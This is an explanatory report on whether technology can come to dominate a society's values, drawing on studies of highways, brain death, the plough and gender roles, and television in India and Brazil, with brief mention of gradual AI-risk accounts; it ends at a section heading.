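# How technology could come to dominate a society's values, and why that would be a civilisational risk

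## What it means for technology to dominate a society's values

Some philosophers, historians and risk researchers hold that technology can change a society's values so much that technical aims, such as efficiency or competitive power, override its other aims. The idea goes back to the nineteenth century, and researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence have taken it up again since 2025. It combines several separate claims, some of which have much better evidence than others.

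The car is a familiar case, and some of its effects have been measured. Between 1950 and 1990 the population of the larger American central cities, counted within their 1950 boundaries, fell by 17 per cent, while their metropolitan areas as a whole grew by 72 per cent. In *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?*, the economist Baum-Snow (2007) estimated how much of this the new highways caused. Growing suburbs also attract roads, so comparing cities with many and few highways would mislead. He instead used a 1947 federal plan that routed highways for trade and defence rather than commuting, and so assigned some cities more highways because of their location. Across 139 metropolitan areas, each new highway through a central city cut that city's population by about 18 per cent. He estimates that without the interstate system the central cities would have grown by about 8 per cent. Highways explain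 about a third of the cities' decline relative to their metropolitan areas. Other researchers he cites point to race, crime and the desegregation of schools.

In January 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 8,512 American adults what kind of community they would choose to live in. *Majority of Americans prefer spread-out communities with big houses* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 55 per cent wanted larger houses farther apart, with schools, shops and restaurants several miles away, while 44 per cent wanted smaller houses within walking distance of those places. The majority's idea of a good life more or less presupposes a car. An earlier Pew report, *A Car is a Necessity* (2010), found that 86 per cent of Americans called the car a necessity, a higher share than for any other item on a list of twelve.

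These surveys do not prove that the car created the preference. Seventy per cent of rural Americans prefer spread-out communities, compared with 39 per cent of urban Americans. We would expect this gap if surroundings shape tastes, but also if people move to places that suit the tastes they already have. Adults under 30 prefer walkable communities by 54 to 46 per cent.

Interest groups and the federal government also helped establish the car's dominance. In 1923 a New York City traffic court judge could still explain that driving was a privilege, which the state might limit or withdraw. Pedestrians had a customary right to the whole street, and their children played in it. By 1930 the street was mainly for motor traffic. In *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, the historian Norton attributes the reversal to a campaign by automotive interest groups, who worked on laws, social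 norms and engineering standards at the same time. He denies that it was a side effect of technical progress. The campaign also changed the language. According to a University of Virginia (2006) article on his research, by 1930 people routinely called pedestrians "jaywalkers" for behaviour that no one would once have criticised. From 1956 the federal government undertook to pay 90 per cent of the cost of building the interstates.

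### Technology, values and value systems

Technology here means artefacts made to serve a purpose, together with the systems and infrastructure they need. A light bulb is a technology, and so are the power lines, transformers and power station it depends on. The Consilience Project, which publishes essays on technology and society, groups technologies into layers, from the single tool through infrastructure to the "technological epoch", a period in which one set of infrastructures supports a whole social system. The layers matter for the argument because hardly anyone can opt out of an infrastructure the way anyone can choose not to use a single tool.

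A value is an aim or standard that people treat as worth serving, such as safety, fairness, speed or piety. A social value system is the ranking of aims that a society's members and institutions use to settle conflicts and justify decisions. Nearly every society values both safety and speed, but societies rank them differently, and the difference shows when one has to give way to the other.

The ranking that institutions act on can differ from the one that members of a society privately hold. *Why do cars get a free ride?* (Walker and te Brömmelstroet, 2025) surveyed 2,035 people in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. On average, respondents thought it slightly more important that people can travel without a car than with one, but they believed that their friends and neighbours put the car first. Two thirds of the American respondents thought they supported non-car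 travel more than other people in their area did, and 8 per cent thought they supported it less. If the respondents resemble their neighbours, many of them are wrong about what their neighbours value, though they may not be representative because they were paid volunteers on an online platform. A society could keep acting on a ranking that many of its members privately reject if each of them assumes that the others accept it.

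### Three claims that writers often run together

The mildest claim is that technology changes values. Philosophers use the term techno-moral change for a change in moral beliefs or practices that a technology helps to cause. Summarising the literature, *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on technologies for managing crises, describes technology and values as evolving together, with new devices sometimes leaving people unsure how to judge a situation, provoking open controversy, or settling into routine with little public debate. This does not imply that efficiency becomes the dominant value. The Consilience Project's own examples include phones that lower the value people place on meeting face to face, and satellite navigation that lowers the value they place on a good sense of direction.

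The claim also does not require technological determinism, the family of views that technology develops largely by its own logic and strongly shapes society. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) defended a "soft determinism" in which the machinery of an age determines what kinds of workers it needs and how they must be supervised. He did not extend this to political systems, since the Soviet Union and the United States ran similar machines under different ones, and he expressly set social attitudes aside. Historians have mostly been more sceptical. Smith (1994) presents the thirteen essays in *Does Technology Drive History?* with the judgement that people who closely study the origins of technologies generally find social products, open to democratic control, which fits Norton's example of the streets.

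A stronger claim is that technical criteria gain authority over other values, so that someone who wants a quiet street or an unhurried hospital ward has to show that it is efficient. Jacques Ellul and Neil Postman are the best-known defenders of this claim. Pope Leo XIV makes a religious version of it in his 2026 encyclical on AI, warning of what follows when "efficiency becomes the ultimate measure of value" (quoted in Catholic World Report's *Magnifica Humanitas*). *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, describes a related belief that technology is superior to all other ways of solving problems. A person can believe this and still call technology a neutral tool, so the dispute over whether tools are neutral does not settle who or what has authority.

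According to the claim about competition, societies that adopt the technology gain power at the expense of societies with other values, so the adopters' values prevail even if nobody changes their mind. The Consilience Project states as a general rule that any worldview which opts out of new technologies becomes "increasingly disempowered". As an example, it says smartphones were optional at first, but going without one later became a serious disadvantage. The essay has no data on which societies lost ground and why, so the rule is a hypothesis.

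Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for all of them. For example, the highways Baum-Snow studied led millions of people to move, but his figures would be the same whether city councils directed traffic engineers or deferred to them.

### A working definition of dominance

By this report's own definition, technology dominates a society's values when technical aims such as efficiency, output or competitive power regularly take priority over other aims in most of the fields where that society makes collective decisions, and when most people and institutions can't bear the consequences of refusing the technology. Both conditions are necessary. If people can bear those consequences, those who disagree can live differently. A society that can't easily refuse a technology but keeps putting other aims first depends on that technology and still decides what to use it for.

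An observer could check for dominance by asking:

- Which aim wins when efficiency conflicts with another? Court rulings, budgets and engineering standards record the answer. Norton reports that traffic engineers stopped holding motorists responsible for congestion and made it their goal to ease the flow of motor vehicles, by restricting other users or rebuilding the streets.
- Who has to give reasons? In the early 1920s the burden lay on the driver. A decade later it had largely moved to the person on foot.
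- Do people judge the same harm by the same rule whether or not the technology causes it?
- What does refusal cost, in income, schooling, services or security?
- In how many fields do the answers point the same way?

A well-known test of the question about harm is *Motonormativity* (Walker, Tapp and Davis, 2023), which randomly gave 2,157 British adults one of two versions of a set of statements. Of those who read that people shouldn't smoke in highly populated areas where others have to breathe the fumes, 75 per cent agreed, compared with 17 per cent of those who read the equivalent statement about driving and car fumes. Some of the gap has an innocent explanation, because a city needs driving for deliveries and ambulances far more than it needs smoking. The later survey by Walker and te Brömmelstroet used five such pairs, and respondents went easier on motoring in three of them. In the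 other two, they were less willing to tax non-drivers for the benefit of drivers than to tax non-cyclists for the benefit of cyclists, and less inclined to call deaths in traffic unavoidable than deaths from disease. One lopsided answer is therefore weak evidence of dominance, and an observer would want to examine many conflicts, including dull ones.

What people lose by refusing a technology is also easy to misjudge, because what they call a necessity is only a proxy for that loss. CBS News' *Luxury Or Necessity?* reports Pew's finding that 32 per cent of Americans called the microwave oven a necessity in 1996, 68 per cent in 2006, and 47 per cent after the recession began. Since the share fell by about a third when money was short, the need was partly a habit. The share for the car fell only from 91 to 86 per cent over the same downturn, which suggests that going without one is a real disadvantage.

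The car does not dominate American values under this definition. Cars took over the streets, and most Americans say they cannot do without them, but their dominance is limited to transport and land use. The harm they cause is therefore sectoral, meaning that it is confined to one field and other institutions can still correct it.

### Why the risk is called civilisational

The word "civilisational" implies breadth, depth and duration. Breadth means that the same aims prevail in work, schooling, medicine, law and government as well as on the roads. Depth means that the change affects how people rank outcomes, not just their habits. Duration means that it lasts for generations, or permanently if there is value lock-in, an event that confines the values powerful actors might hold to a much smaller set than before. Such an outcome differs from extinction because people survive it, and they might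 be comfortable and content. It also differs from a single disaster, such as a reactor accident, because people would lose the standards by which they could recognise what had gone wrong and begin to repair it.

Researchers on AI risk draw a similar contrast between sudden and gradual catastrophe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) reviews two of the gradual accounts, both from 2025. Atoosa Kasirzadeh expects many smaller harms to accumulate and wear down society's resilience until society collapses. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. Both accounts rest on systemic risk, the risk that failures spread through connected institutions until the whole system stops working properly.

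A language model is an AI system trained on text to produce text, such as the models behind chatbots. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Researchers can experiment on language models today, but claims about what AGI would do to a society are forecasts.

### From Marx to the study of long-term risk

- 1847: Karl Marx writes that the hand-mill gives society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist.
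- 1904: Thorstein Veblen argues that work with machines trains people to think in terms of impersonal cause and effect.
- 1934: Lewis Mumford argues that the clock, and the regular habits that went with it, prepared Europe for industry.
- 1954: Jacques Ellul argues that technique, his term for all methods chosen for their efficiency, in any field and with or without machines, has escaped human direction.
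- 1967: Heilbroner confines the problem of determinism to an epoch in which technical change runs free and the means of controlling it are still rudimentary.
- 1977: Langdon Winner describes reverse adaptation, the adjustment of human ends to fit the means available.
- 1992: Neil Postman describes a culture that looks to technology for its authority.
- 2015: Pope Francis criticises a "technocratic paradigm", a phrase that Leo XIV applies to AI in 2026.
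- 2020: Toby Ord counts a future in which humanity survives but permanently loses its potential as an existential catastrophe.
- 2025: Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues publish their gradual accounts of AI risk.

### The steps the argument needs

Getting from a changed street to a civilisational risk takes six steps, and each of them could fail.

1. Technologies change what people value as well as what they do. This fails if the values came first, or if organised interests did the persuading and the technology was merely their occasion.
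2. Technical aims turn from means into the measure of everything else. This fails if people go on treating efficiency as one aim among several and overrule it when they care to.
3. Competition carries the result to societies that would have refused it. This fails if refusal is affordable. Heilbroner notes that manufacture with interchangeable parts appeared in France and then in England, took root in neither for want of government interest or a market, and succeeded in America.
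4. Failures in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another, so that no institution corrects the rest. This fails if people resist in time.
5. The change becomes too costly to undo, or AI makes it permanent. This fails if a later generation can still change course at a price it is willing to pay.
6. The outcome is worse by some standard that does not simply assume the old values were right. This fails if those who live under the new values have good reason to prefer them.

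Jedlička's main objection is to the fourth step. He argues that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, include only feedback that makes matters worse, and so depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. The objection is good but limited. Jedlička calls his historical analogies mainly heuristic, and they show only that resistance could redirect the process, not that it will.

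The argument has six steps, so a reader who gives each one an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 26 per cent. The outcome can still be bad if only some of the steps hold. If only the first two do, technology has taken over the values of a profession, a sector or perhaps one country, but people elsewhere still have the means and the motive to object.

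## How a technology changes moral beliefs

In the early 1950s hospitals began to use mechanical ventilators, which pump air into a patient's lungs and so keep the heart beating. Doctors could already record the brain's electrical activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which dated from the 1930s, and they found that some patients on ventilators had none. These patients' hearts still beat, so by the usual sign they were alive, but doctors often took a flat EEG to mean that the patient would not survive. Less than twenty years later the medical profession had a new definition of death, and new answers about when a doctor may switch off a ventilator and when a surgeon may remove an organ. This change is a standard example of techno-moral change, and its steps are unusually well documented.

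### From the ventilator to brain death

At first it was unclear how to think about these patients. *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) quotes the neurologist C. Miller Fisher, who said in 1955 that doctors had no language to describe or rate comatose patients. In 1957 anaesthesiologists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance, and he told them that defining death was a job for doctors, and for anaesthesiologists in particular. Two American newspapers drew opposite conclusions from his answer. One reported that doctors had the right to do everything possible to keep such a patient alive, and the other that they were free to withdraw artificial methods.

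Transplant surgery made it more urgent to decide when a patient is dead. Surgeons first transplanted a kidney successfully in 1954 and a heart in 1967. A healthy person can give up one kidney and live, but surgeons accepted that they could not take organs from a dying patient before death. A symposium in 1966 could not agree on whether to redefine death, and some participants warned against doing so just to make transplants easier. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School took up these questions. Its chairman, Beecher, worried mainly about what to do at the bedside. Schwab, a neurologist who had taken EEG readings from an emergency patient as early as 1941, wanted to know which physical signs mark death. Some members wanted criteria that would not hold back transplantation. They argued over whether to propose criteria for irreversible coma, criteria for brain death or a new definition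 of death. The criteria they settled on soon became authoritative.

Both before and after 1968, surgeons had to wait until a dying donor was dead before taking a vital organ. But after 1968, "the dead" included people whom a doctor in 1950 would have called alive. An opinion poll about the rule might have found no change.

This outcome required the ventilator, but also the EEG, a new kind of surgery and a committee with the authority to decide. Critics have complained ever since that the committee gave too much weight to the supply of organs. If they are right, the needs of a medical technique helped to define a moral term, which would be a small case of reverse adaptation.

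### Six mechanisms

John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra (2023) sort the ways technologies change morality into six mechanisms. Two affect how people make decisions, three how they relate to one another, and one how they perceive a situation. Danaher and Sætra deal only with moral beliefs and practices, and leave open whether moral truth itself ever changes. They illustrate the mechanisms but do not try to measure which matters most.

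The most obvious way a technology changes moral beliefs is by adding options. Once ventilators existed, somebody had to decide when to let a patient with no brain activity die. A new option can also take away an excuse. People with mobile phones have to explain why they did not answer, whereas nobody minded when people with only a wired telephone missed a call because they were out. Even the few devices that seem to remove options add one for somebody else. An alcohol interlock stops a drunk driver from starting the car, but it gives a court, for instance, the option of imposing it.

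Sometimes a technology changes the money, effort, risk or harm to reputation that an existing option involves. Effective contraception cut the yearly risk of unwanted pregnancy from more than 85 per cent to less than 5 per cent, by some estimates, and the taboo on sex outside marriage weakened. Technology can also make things harder to obtain, as Danaher and Sætra suggest digital media have done with true beliefs. People might respond by settling for something easier to get, such as reassurance or loyalty to their own side, or they might value the truth more because it is scarce. Both responses are plausible, so knowing that something has become easier or harder to obtain is not enough to predict whether people will value it more or less.

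Technologies also make new relationships possible. Transport and communications let a gay teenager in a conservative village find friends elsewhere, and contact with distant people can lead others to take their interests into account. Robots may be a further case. In separate work, Danaher has argued that relationships with machines can have the same kind of value as relationships with people, while Sætra thinks that love for a robot would be deficient because it would rest on power, convenience and control rather than on mutual respect.

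A technology can change what people in existing relationships expect of each other. On one account, washing machines and prepared meals freed women for careers outside the home, and in time people came to expect them to have careers. Other researchers reply that families came to expect cleaner clothes, so women kept doing the washing and did more of it. Only the first account describes a step towards equality, but Danaher and Sætra do not choose between the two. With email, many workplaces came to expect prompt replies, and some countries have since restricted out-of-hours email by law.

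Technology can also change the balance of power between people. The sociologist Stephen Barley studied American car dealers before and after customers could shop by telephone and internet. In the showroom, salespeople often lied and created a false sense of urgency, and buyers found it hard to leave. Salespeople became more honest once buyers could compare prices and hang up. Barley's study is among the better evidence for the six mechanisms because he interviewed and observed the people involved, but it shows a change in conduct, and the salespeople may not have come to disapprove of lying any more than before.

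The last way a technology changes moral beliefs is by changing how people see things. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek gives the example of the ultrasound scan, which shows parents an image of the foetus and also checks for signs of disease, for instance by measuring the fold of the neck. He argues that parents come to see the foetus as a possible patient, and that where abortion is available, expecting a child partly becomes choosing one. The effect depends on what the parents already believed. The image may strengthen the belief of someone who regards the foetus as an unborn child.

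Most technologies work through several of these mechanisms at once. The ventilator added an option, the EEG changed what doctors could perceive, doctors acquired a duty to decide when to stop treatment, and transplantation connected a dying patient with a stranger who needed a kidney.

### Second-order effects and changed concepts

A change in one moral belief can lead to changes in others. The economist Marina Adshade argues that contraception made sex outside marriage acceptable, and that more children were then born outside marriage because some couples did not use contraception or it failed. As these children became common, the stigma attached to them faded.

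Jeroen Hopster has added another mechanism, conceptual mediation, by which technologies change the concepts people use to make moral judgements. Brain death is the clearest example. Such changes are easy to miss because people can keep stating a rule in the same words while what it permits changes.

The meaning of "pregnant" also changed somewhat, as Nickel and colleagues show in their history of the home pregnancy test, which reached the market in the late 1970s. A woman could now find out in private whether she was pregnant and decide what to do before any doctor knew. Many couples were pleased, but some medical professionals objected, and in 1976 one of them wrote to the *American Journal of Public Health* to ask for a law limiting the use of such "potentially dangerous kits". The test reduced uncertainty for women and couples but made the authority of medical professionals less certain.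 Nickel and colleagues think this uneven uncertainty explains why some moral changes cause an uproar while others pass almost unnoticed, since people argue most when they can't tell which of their values applies.

### Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs

A list of mechanisms does not show that technology has ever changed a whole society's morals. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022) starts with four large moral changes and examines what technology contributed to each.

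Duelling died out in Britain by the middle of the nineteenth century. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah thinks this was partly because the middle classes took it up, so it stopped being a mark of aristocratic honour. Hopster and colleagues add that the pistol made duelling accessible to them. Fencing took years of training that mostly aristocrats had, whereas anyone could fire a pistol. Pistols also made duels less deadly, because early ones were inaccurate and duellists discouraged improvements such as sights and rifling. The historian Robert Shoemaker, who supplies much of the evidence for this explanation, rejects its central link. In his London data the great majority of duellists were gentlemen both in 1660–1724 and in 1775–1800, although the share of others rose. He thinks duelling declined because gentlemen came to admire self-control, and because lawsuits and newspaper statements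 gave them other ways to defend a reputation.

The contraceptive pill has a stronger claim to have changed moral beliefs. In the early 1970s, 29 per cent of Americans judged premarital sex "not wrong at all", and by the 2010s the figure was 55 per cent. But the pill helped to spread values that some people had held before it existed. Margaret Sanger had campaigned for birth control since at least 1921, and in the 1950s her organisation and the philanthropist Katherine McCormick helped to pay for the research that produced the pill.

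Moral beliefs about meat may still be changing, and technology both helps and hinders that change. Activists film inside factory farms, but antibiotics and vaccines make such farms possible, and the farms' walls keep the animals out of sight. Most Americans tell pollsters that animals deserve some protection, yet people in North America and Europe have produced and eaten more and more meat since the 1960s. Hopster and colleagues expect that convincing meat substitutes would make the moral objection easier to act on, and perhaps to feel. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who argues that slavery became easier to condemn once wage labour offered a workable alternative.

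The plough affected moral beliefs slowly. Ploughing takes upper-body strength and is hard to combine with looking after small children, so societies that relied on it tended to send men to the fields and keep women at home. A statistical study links past use of the plough to weaker belief in women's equality today. Hopster and colleagues say they do not know what these societies believed before they had ploughs, so they call this a divergence between societies rather than a revolution within one.

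Hopster and colleagues draw five patterns from the four cases. Technologies open new courses of action and change the benefits and drawbacks of each course, much as in Danaher and Sætra's account. They can destabilise an old norm by admitting new people to a practice, as the pistol may have done. They can create a "moral niche", an environment in which some norms survive more easily than others, as the plough did. Activists and their opponents can also use them as instruments, as Sanger and the meat industry did. The niche is the most useful addition, because it explains how a norm could last long after people have forgotten the practical reason for it. The cases can't show how often any of this happens, because Hopster and colleagues chose them for the apparent importance of technology in each and examined no case in which an important invention left morals unchanged.

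### The objection that artefacts are neutral

Many people would say that all of this puts the values in the wrong place. A hammer can build a house or crush a skull, and the values belong to whoever is holding it. The philosopher Joseph Pitt has given the fullest defence of this view, the neutrality thesis. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, reduces his argument to two premises:

1. An artefact embodies moral values only if we can identify those values in it empirically.
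2. We cannot identify moral values in an artefact empirically.

If both premises are true, no artefact embodies moral values. Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. The second premise relies on this definition, because steel and plastic can't endorse anything.

Heyndels replies that the definition confuses endorsing something with the thing endorsed. Values such as fairness and loyalty are things people endorse, not acts of endorsement. He also denies that anyone can describe an artefact properly in physical terms alone. To explain what the spikes on a city bench are, one has to say that somebody put them there to keep homeless people from lying down. An investigator can discover such a purpose, or an unintended harm, by ordinary means.

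The best-known reply is Langdon Winner's essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", published in *Daedalus* in 1980. Its first example is a group of about two hundred low bridges over Long Island's parkways, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Citing Robert Caro's biography of the planner Robert Moses, Winner says Moses had the bridges built low to keep out twelve-foot-tall buses, and with them the poor and black New Yorkers who travelled by bus to places like Jones Beach.

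Critics including Bernward Joerges, and Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper, have disputed the history behind the story of Moses's bridges since 1999. Heyndels points out that their criticism does not rescue the neutrality thesis. Pitt holds that artefacts cannot embody values, so a single possible case would refute him, even if Moses never built it. This argument is logically correct, but it doesn't show what technologies have actually done. If other rules already kept buses off the parkways, or if buses reached the beach by other roads, the bridges themselves excluded hardly anyone, whatever Moses intended.

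Two of Winner's other examples don't depend on the bridges. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his Chicago factory in order to break the skilled workers' union. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he gave them up after three years, by which time the union was broken. The University of California researchers who developed the mechanical tomato harvester had no such aim, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs.

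Pitt could accept both stories by saying that it was McCormick who wanted to break the union, and that the harvester had effects rather than values. Winner's subject is also slightly different from values, since by politics he means arrangements of power and authority. His strongest claim is that a few technologies can't work without a particular arrangement. An atomic bomb, for example, needs a strict chain of command whether a democracy or a dictatorship owns it. For most technologies he makes the weaker claim that they suit some arrangements better than others.

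Verbeek argues that people make moral decisions together with their technologies, which shape what they notice and can do but don't determine what they decide. He therefore rejects the choice between locating values in the technology and locating them in the user. Parents looking at a scan still decide for themselves, but the scan has partly defined what they are deciding about.

The Consilience Project goes further than Verbeek and holds that technologies "encode practices and values into the societies that adopt them". Its best example is the bathroom scale. Once people could weigh themselves at home, many came to treat their weight as the measure of their health, although doctors have better ones, such as blood pressure. The essay uses "encode" for both the aims that designers build in and the values that users pick up later. The scale is an example only of the second, since nobody designed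 it to make people obsessive. The essay also cites a correlation between the availability of scales and cases of anorexia, but worry about weight could just as easily lead people to buy scales. Elsewhere it makes the more cautious claim that technologies and value systems evolve together without either determining the other.

The six mechanisms can operate whether or not technology is neutral. Danaher and Sætra treat technologies mainly as tools that people make to reach their goals, which is close to Pitt's view. Even a perfectly neutral ventilator would have left doctors with patients they could not classify. The answer does affect how much blame designers deserve because, as Heyndels notes, a developer can use the claim of neutrality to deny responsibility for the results.

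### Why the mechanisms have no fixed direction

These mechanisms don't push values towards efficiency or power in particular. The pill favoured sexual freedom, online shopping favoured honesty among car dealers, and hidden cameras on farms favour compassion for animals. People may disagree about whether these changes are good, but none of them makes a technical aim the dominant value.

A few examples do point that way, such as the expectation of instant replies. Sætra suggests another, which is still a conjecture: people who get used to robots may begin to think of human beings as a kind of machine, treat any departure from machine-like rationality as an error, and accept algorithms that correct it.

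Winner comes closest to saying in which direction a technology changes moral beliefs. In his Daedalus essay he argues that in societies built on large technical systems, moral reasons other than practical necessity come to look obsolete. People who appeal to liberty or justice are told that this is "no way to run a railroad". His example is plutonium. If power stations recycled it as fuel, thieves could steal it, and the legal scholar Russell Ayres predicted that governments would then find it very easy to justify searches, informers and wiretaps. As evidence that such reasoning spreads beyond power stations, Winner cites a study of American executives who wished that government ran more like a firm, though he concedes that this evidence is far from conclusive.

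Values would drift towards technical aims only if something preserved the changes that serve technical systems and removed the others. Dependence on those systems might do this within a country, and rivalry might do it between countries, but each claim needs its own evidence. Measuring how far the values of whole populations have moved requires data from many societies rather than case studies.

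## What ploughs, energy and television did to the values of whole populations

Economists try to measure how much a technology changed a population's values by comparing societies that adopted it with societies that adopted it later or not at all. The comparison that goes back furthest is about the plough.

### The plough and women's work

In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup proposed that plough farming put men in the fields and kept women at home, and that this shaped beliefs about women's place. She suggested that people came to see the arrangement as natural, and still did long after most had left farming.

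In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) combined anthropologists' records of pre-industrial farming with a map of the world's languages to estimate the share of each country's people whose ancestors used the plough. Across 165 countries, an average of 51 per cent of women were in the labour force in 2000. The figure was about 12 percentage points lower where everyone's ancestors had used the plough than where nobody's had, after allowing for present income and for older differences in climate, livestock and political organisation.

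Among some 80,000 people in 74 countries, those living in districts of plough ancestry were also 19 percentage points more likely to agree that men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce. Agreement ranged from 3.6 per cent in Iceland to 99.6 per cent in Egypt. When Alesina and colleagues compared only districts within the same country, the 19-point gap shrank to 10 points and was barely statistically significant, and the gap in women's employment disappeared. Because a district is a poor guide to a person's ancestry, they also used censuses that record ethnicity, covering 4.5 million women in eight countries. There the employment gap averaged 4 percentage points, with no clear gap in Mongolia or the Philippines.

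Societies that already kept women at home may have been quicker to adopt the plough, so none of this proves that the plough was the cause. To address this, Alesina and colleagues looked at which crops the ancestors' land could grow. A plough is very useful for wheat, barley and rye, because farmers must prepare a lot of land for them in a short time. It is less useful for sorghum and millet, which are also ancient cereals with similar yields and uses. Soil and climate determine which of these crops will grow, whatever the local people believe about women. The economists used the land's suitability to predict who would have adopted the plough, then related women's position today to that prediction alone. The estimated effect on women's employment rose from about 12 points to about 22.

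The 22-point figure is unreliable because the method works only if the land affected women's work solely through the plough, and the paper's own figures suggest this is not true for employment. Land suited to sorghum and millet did not make people's ancestors significantly less likely to plough. Yet women's employment today is about 19 points higher where all the ancestral land could grow these crops than where none of it could, so something else about such places must affect employment. A standard statistical test of whether the two kinds of land imply the same effect of the plough also fails for employment, although it passes for women's ownership of firms and their seats in parliament.

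The children of immigrants provide a better test of whether the plough affected values, as opposed to laws or job markets. Those who grow up in the same country face the same laws and employers but learn some of their values from parents who came from different places. Among 57,000 American daughters of immigrants, those whose fathers came from plough-using societies were about 4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. A husband's ancestry also predicted whether his wife worked. In Europe, among 13,000 children of immigrants, plough ancestry raised agreement that men have more right to scarce jobs by about 7 points, from an average of 32 per cent. These gaps are between a third and a half as large as the corresponding gaps across countries. Alesina and colleagues take that fraction as a rough measure of how much of the effect families pass on. Emigrants are not typical of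 the countries they leave, and many settle among people of the same origin, so the fraction could be too high or too low.

Later researchers have mostly confirmed the correlation. Vu (2025), in *Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality*, found that it holds for other measures of inequality and after correcting for similarities between neighbouring countries. Baiardi and Naghi reanalysed the data with machine learning in 2024 and found a larger effect on employment, according to *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications. These results make it unlikely that the original finding was a fluke of one statistical model, but better models can't show what people believed before they had ploughs.

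The norms have not lasted equally well everywhere. Another version of Vu's paper, *Revisiting the Ancient Origins of Gender Inequality*, reports that families passed them on much more weakly where their ancestors lived through unstable climates between 500 and 1900. This makes sense if people rely on inherited rules mainly when their world is still similar to their grandparents'. *Traditional Agricultural Practices and the Sex Ratio Today* finds that descendants of plough users have more males for every female, and that the imbalance is greater in older age groups. The preference for sons may be fading, but neglect of girls would produce the same pattern, because more of them would die as each age group grew older.

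### Cable television in Indian villages

Television can reach a village in a single year, so researchers can observe the same people before and after it arrives. *The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) used a survey that interviewed women in rural India in each of three years. Of the 180 villages surveyed, 91 already had cable, 21 got it during the survey and 68 remained without it. Within about a year of cable arriving, women became less accepting of wife-beating and less likely to want their next child to be a boy, they gained more say in household decisions, and fertility fell.

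Attitudes to violence changed little. The survey listed six situations, such as a wife neglecting the children or cooking badly, and women said in which of them a husband may beat his wife. On average, they accepted 0.16 fewer of the six after cable arrived. Women also gained autonomy, becoming 8 percentage points more likely to have a say in major household purchases.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reran the analysis with the original data and code. They reproduced most of the results but found several reasons to trust them less. Jensen and Oster had described one of the six situations as a wife's family failing to provide expected jewellery or money, but the interviewers had asked about a wife who misused household money or spent it on herself, because a recent case of alleged dowry murder had made the original question too sensitive. About 80 per cent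 of the women surveyed in Tamil Nadu accepted a beating in that situation, whereas 3 per cent had accepted one over dowry in a national survey. Without this question, cable's effect on attitudes to violence falls by a third and is only marginally significant. Cable also had no effect on the share of women who rejected beating in all six situations.

The effects were also confined to women with some schooling. More than half of the women surveyed had none, and cable barely changed their autonomy or their attitudes to violence. Lack of exposure does not fully explain this. Among unschooled women with no television at home, 38 per cent watched every week in villages with cable, compared with 7 per cent in villages without it.

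Iversen and Palmer-Jones's most serious objection is that the sample was too small. Only 21 villages went from having no cable to having it, and their simulations suggest that a survey of this design would usually miss effects as small as those reported. In studies this weak, a larger share of the significant results are flukes. Nobody assigned cable to villages at random, as experimenters can with chatbots, so a new road or employer might have arrived at the same time. Jensen and Oster have replied at length, according to a World Bank blog post. The original study had no analysis plan fixed in advance, which matters because the result depends heavily on how one combines the survey questions.

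### Soap operas and births in Brazil

The Brazilian evidence is stronger, partly because it covers far more places and years. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) followed the spread of Globo, the network that produced nearly all of Brazil's soap operas. In 115 of these programmes broadcast between 1965 and 1999, 72 per cent of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21 per cent had one, while real Brazilian women were having nearly six children each in 1970.

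In a 2008 version of the paper, La Ferrara and colleagues compared 3,475 areas that began to receive Globo's signal in different years. Coverage reduced a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by about 0.6 percentage points, or 6 per cent of the average, about as much as two more years of schooling would. Births did not change among women under 25 but fell by 11 per cent among those aged 35 to 44, so women apparently stopped having children earlier rather than delaying their first.

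Births fell only after Globo's signal reached an area, and an area's future coverage did not predict its current births. Governments also handed out broadcasting licences largely as political favours. These facts make it less likely that Globo expanded first into places where families were already shrinking.

La Ferrara and colleagues also have evidence that the content of the soap operas mattered, not just access to television. Parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name their children after characters in that year's soap operas. A rival network that relied on Mexican and American imports had no significant effect on births. Globo's effect was larger among women close in age to the main characters, and in years after plots about upward social mobility. It was also largest among poorer and less educated women, the opposite of the pattern in India. One plausible explanation is that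 Globo's writers used everyday speech and familiar settings, so viewers needed no schooling to recognise themselves in the characters.

The study's main weakness here is that it measures births and not attitudes, which the census did not record. Some women may have learned that small families were possible without coming to think them better.

The history of Globo also complicates any claim that technology imposes technical aims. Brazil's military government promoted the network to unite the country and control political information, but many of its scriptwriters opposed the regime and filled their plots with women's independence, criticism of machismo and doubts about traditional religion. Television carried the values of this small group of writers into tens of millions of homes. The same transmitters could have carried other stories, and the evidence from imported programmes suggests that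 births would then have fallen less.

### Morris's theory of energy and values

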